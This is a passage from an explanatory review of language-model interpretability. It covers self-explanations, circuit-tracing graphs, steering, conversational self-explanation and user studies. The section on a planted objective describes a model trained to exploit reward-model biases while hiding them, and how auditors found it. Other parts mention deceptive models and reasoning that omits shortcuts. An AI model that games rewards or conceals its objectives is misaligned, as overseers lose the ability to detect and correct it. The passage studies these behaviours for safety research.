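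The participants' comments suggest that self-explanations work when they state a criterion that people can apply to the new question. For instance, an explanation that mentioned a free lunch programme for eligible pupils helped someone predict the answer to a question about how many pupils are guaranteed lunch. When the follow-up changed a condition that the explanation hadn't mentioned, people had no basis for predicting the answer. Some also abandoned a correct prediction because of a persuasive detail that was irrelevant to the new answer.

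In Hong and Roth's study, language models gained far more than people did from the same kinds of explanation, about 15 points for a stronger judge and 30 for a weaker one. On the questions that people also answered, the language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. Mayne and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence that self-explanations contain usable information, but weak evidence that people can use it.

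### How to trace one answer through a model

A tracing graph is a local explanation that shows which internal steps led to one token of an answer, without relying on the model's own account. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method Anthropic used to detect the invented cosine.

Neurons make poor units for such a graph because a single neuron often responds to many unrelated things. One likely reason is that the network represents more concepts than it has neurons. The researchers therefore train a second network whose units, called features, more often respond to one recognisable concept. These are internal features, unlike the input features of a loan model.

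At each layer *l* of the original model, the second network reads the model's current state *xₗ* and computes its internal features *aₗ*. It then uses the internal features from that layer and all earlier ones to imitate the output *yₗ* of the layer's neurons:

aₗ = threshold(Eₗ xₗ), ŷₗ = Σ Dₖₗ aₖ,

where the sum runs over the layers *k* up to *l*, *E* and *D* are learned weights, and the threshold sets weak activations to zero. Training minimises

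Σ ‖yₗ − ŷₗ‖² + λ Σ tanh(c × ‖Dᵢ‖ × aᵢ).

The first sum, over layers, penalises poor imitation, and the second, over internal features *i*, penalises having many features active at once. The largest version built for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million internal features, with an average of 235 active on any one token.

In the terms used for simpler models, this is a surrogate. But it imitates every layer instead of only the final output, so it can carry information about the model's parts. From it, researchers build a graph for one prompt in five steps:

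1. They run the prompt through the original model and record which parts of the text it draws on at each point, a pattern known as attention. They hold this pattern fixed.
2. They add error terms that make up the difference between the surrogate and the original, so that the outputs match exactly.
3. They calculate how much each active internal feature contributes to each later one. The contribution is its activation times the strength of the connection, so an activation of 4 and a connection of 0.5 contribute 2.
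4. They remove the parts of the graph with little influence on the answer. This typically cuts the number of internal features and other nodes to a tenth and loses about 20 percent of the behaviour explained.
5. They label the remaining internal features by looking at texts that activate them, and group those with similar roles.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, wrote "Austin" to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, internal features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to make "Austin" more likely. The graph also links Dallas directly to Austin, so the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

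Since the graph describes the surrogate, it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated features for California instead. The model then answered "Sacramento".

### How often tracing works

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and even in these the graphs capture only a small part of what the model did.

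Many failures come from holding attention fixed. When the model correctly answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that it did so because internal features marked B as the correct option's letter. It didn't show how the model had recognised 1945 as the right year, which is what a reader would want to know. In other cases, too many of the nodes are error terms. When the model refused a request for malicious software written in scrambled spelling, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers couldn't trace the reason for the refusal.

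Graphs also omit inactive internal features, although their inactivity can matter. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that promote declining to answer, and recognising a familiar name suppresses them. To explain why the model answered a question about Michael Jordan, a researcher needs to know what kept those features inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found the features by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person.

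The checks partly support the graphs that work. One internal feature's influence on another in the graph correlated at 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. But when the researchers disturbed both the surrogate model and the original, the results diverged more with each layer. A graph is therefore more reliable for steps that are close together than for a long chain of steps.

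### From many graphs to a global account

Collecting graphs does not explain the whole model, for much the same reason that LIME's formula for one applicant fails for another. Each graph's attention pattern and error terms are specific to one prompt, and another prompt may activate different internal features for what looks like the same step. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completed with "during" and looked for an internal feature that was active in all of them, but found none.

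One problem with using the full catalogue of internal features as a global account is its size. Reading 30 million labels at one a second, eight hours a day, would take nearly three years.

The catalogue is also incomplete. Its reconstructions of Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal activity had an error of about 22 percent, and the contents of the missing part are unknown. Larger catalogues reduce the error but tend to split general concepts into narrower ones. Sometimes a narrow feature takes over part of a general one, leaving, for example, a feature for all US cities except New York and Los Angeles. A reader who trusted the label "US cities" would wrongly expect this feature to be active for those two cities, which are the ones people ask about most.

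A catalogue lists parts without showing how they work together. General circuits, which describe connections that hold for every prompt, are meant to fill this gap. The surrogate's weights supply a fixed connection *V* between any two internal features, but many strong connections link features that are never active together and so have no effect. Ameisen and colleagues filter these out with

adjusted connection = V × average(aₛ × aₜ) / average(aₜ),

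where *s* is the earlier internal feature, *t* is the later one, and the averages run over many texts. If the two are never active together, the result is zero. This makes the connections much easier to interpret, but it also deletes any connection through which one internal feature reliably silences another. The link between familiar names and declining to answer could disappear in this way.

General circuits have worked best in narrow domains. Ameisen and colleagues studied how the model adds two numbers from 0 to 99, a task with only 10,000 possible problems. For 36 + 59, one set of internal features computes the last digit, 5, while others estimate the size of the answer, and together they produce 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98. The same types of connection appeared across the whole range of problems.

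Here the researchers could check each label against every possible input, and they found several mistakes. They had labeled one internal feature "the sum ends in 5", but it responded to adding numbers that end in 6 and 9. Nobody can check every input for a feature that concerns, for example, refusing requests, because the possible requests are endless.

### Changing internal features and watching the output

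Replacing Texas with California is an example of steering, in which researchers strengthen or suppress a model's internal features while it runs. Steering is exploration if it leaves the model's learned numbers unchanged, although a developer could also keep the features altered as a correction. Like setting the pressure in the rocket experiment, steering lets researchers create a combination that would not occur by itself and observe the result.

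Before Claude 3.5 Haiku began the second line of a rhyming couplet, internal features for possible last words, such as "rabbit", were already active on the line break. Lindsey and colleagues steered the model by suppressing these features and activating one for "green". This changed the probability of the final word, but only when they did it at the line break. The model's output alone could not have shown that these features influenced the final word. Lindsey and colleagues found such features in about half of the poems they examined.

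A successful intervention doesn't confirm every detail of an explanation. Lindsey and colleagues usually changed whole groups of internal features at once and chose the layers where the effect was largest. Some of the agreement between graph and experiment is also automatic, because the method fixes activity in the earlier layers at the values it predicts. They therefore treat the effect on the model's output as the most important evidence.

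In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced a public version of the method for models whose weights anyone can download, with a website for exploring the graphs. More people can now try such experiments, but neither tracing paper tested whether running them makes people better at predicting what a model will do.

### Models that teach people about themselves

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that the model should take an active part in helping people understand it. Over a long conversation, it would estimate what a person knows and misunderstands, offer explanations without waiting for the right question, and adapt them as the person learns. This resembles the earlier idea of a system that tracks its user's understanding, but here the model would be explaining itself. A conversational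 explainer for a lending model can take its answers from SHAP or a counterfactual search, whereas a language model describing itself unaided has no such independent calculation to draw on.

Kim and colleagues use chess as an example. Earlier research had extracted unfamiliar concepts from AlphaZero, a chess program stronger than any person, and taught them to grandmasters. A conversational version of this teaching could find out that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positions, then set puzzles just beyond the player's ability. Another proposal, "open-model surgery", combines conversation with steering. Researchers would alter the model's internal features and ask it to explain what changed, much as surgeons talk to patients who are awake during brain surgery. A model that gave false explanations would have to keep them consistent with evidence the researchers could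 see.

These examples are hypothetical, and the paper reports no experiment. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the approach relies on a cooperative model and may miss important behaviour in a deceptive one. They also warn that a model's picture of its user can affect its behaviour in subtle and unwanted ways. A model might give a hesitant user the explanation she finds most agreeable.

*Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) objects that the result depends on how the conversation goes. Two people who ask different questions may end up understanding the same model differently, and other researchers can't easily repeat either conversation. Kim and colleagues suggest ending with a written summary that people can compare and criticise. A summary makes disagreements visible, but the model writes it too, so somebody still has to test it against what the model does.

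### Searching a model for a planted objective

An audit is a stricter test than a conversation with a cooperative model. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a language model a hidden objective. Another program, called a reward model, often scores language models during training. The researchers trained their model on invented research about the biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate. They then rewarded it for exploiting some of these biases and penalised it for mentioning them. The model also came to exploit biases it had never been rewarded for exploiting, such as a preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself.

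Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only send prompts and read the replies, did not. This result is some of the best evidence that access beyond conversation helps people find out what a model is doing. It doesn't show how much the internal features contributed, because the successful teams could also search the training data. Four teams are also too few for a precise comparison.

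Lindsey and colleagues later traced the same model, already knowing what to look for. One internal feature that represented the reward models' biases was active in all 100 short dialogues, but in only one of the same 100 messages when they removed the dialogue format. Suppressing this and related features lowered the probability that the model would start a verse about its own poem from about 48 to 12 percent. Most of the push towards chocolate, however, came from a separate habit of mentioning it in recipes, a difference that a single label for the objective would have hidden.

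Since the researchers knew the hidden objective in advance, this is evidence that the graphs can describe such an objective, not that people would discover one with them. A reader commenting on *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's post about the research, asked to see the method tried in hard auditing games. The most useful test would give every team the same data and time, but let only some use the graphs.

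### What ordinary users and practitioners learn

Three small studies from 2026 tested tools for people who do not specialize in how models work internally. In *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026), 18 computer science students used an interactive website that showed how a 7-billion-parameter language model produced its answers. The site included tracing graphs, and another AI model described each chart in words. Students with little experience of language models answered 95 percent of the comprehension questions correctly, and the most experienced students answered all of them correctly.

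Eidt and Feldhus conclude that the descriptions helped close the gap between novices and experts. But no group used the charts without the descriptions, and almost everyone got almost everything right, so the test couldn't reveal much about differences between people. The questions were also about the charts, so students could have answered them without being able to predict what the language model would write next.

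*Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (Han, Balepur and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing deep understanding, because its participants had to learn where a system fails. The system translated spoken French into English text. For each of 16 passages, 45 people chose which sentences to send to a professional translator, so that a separate program could answer a question about the passage. They earned 12 points for a correct answer, minus points for every sentence they sent, and lost points if an important error remained.

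People generally got better at finding the harmful errors as they went along, but those with little French did not. They tended to send more sentences instead of choosing more carefully. This fits Chen and colleagues' argument about outside knowledge.

One group also saw the system's transcript of the French, which helped them most in learning where the system fails. Another group saw suspected errors highlighted, which raised accuracy, but people relied on the highlights too much and learned less about the system. Each group had only 15 members, so these comparisons are tentative. The program that produced the highlights also had a correct English version to check against, an advantage it would rarely have in practice.

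A different problem for practitioners is that a system may produce thousands of explanations. An interviewee in *ExCritique* (Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque, 2026) said that in practice people check a sample, "which is not very satisfactory". In November 2026, the researchers reported testing an interactive display for explanations that AI models had written about pictures. The display showed the distribution of automatic quality scores and let people open any case to see the picture and the evidence for the score. The 16 participants, all AI researchers or practitioners, identified more potential problems when using it than when using a spreadsheet-like display.

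This result modestly supports combining an overview, single cases and exploration, although some participants preferred the simpler display for close reading. However, the participants were judging explanations, and an explanation can describe a picture accurately without reflecting how the model reached its answer.

### Whether full reverse engineering is the right goal

Reverse engineering a model means working out its complete mechanism from its learned numbers. The best reason to attempt this is that every other source of information can leave out what matters most. A model can write reasoning that omits its shortcuts, as Google's training run showed, and no set of test prompts covers every situation in which a model might behave badly. *Tracing Thought in Language Models* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in April 2025 that the lack of understanding of how AI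 works is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". Kim and colleagues favour conversation for many purposes but agree that looking inside the model may suit high-stakes safety work better, because it aims at completeness.

However, completeness can conflict with human understanding. A tracing graph for a short prompt can have millions of connections, which is too many for a person to follow. Researchers therefore simplify it, but the simplified version leaves out part of the mechanism. Kim and colleagues add that non-specialists risk falling behind as models advance, and that helping them understand is worth doing for its own sake. A complete description that only a few laboratories could read would not help them.

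Current results don't settle whether a complete description is possible. The method succeeded about a quarter of the time on one small model from 2024. It may improve, or the low rate may be a sign that much of what models do has no simple description. But researchers don't always need the whole mechanism. They confirmed the Texas step and the invented cosine with partial graphs, because each question was specific and they could test the answer by changing something. Ruling out every hidden objective requires much more, since an objective might lie in the part of the model that the graphs leave out.

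Ameisen and colleagues suggest that it may one day be enough for other AI systems to interpret the internal features. A program could then search all 30 million features for signs of deception, which no person could do. That might make models safer, but people relying on the program would need to know when it fails.
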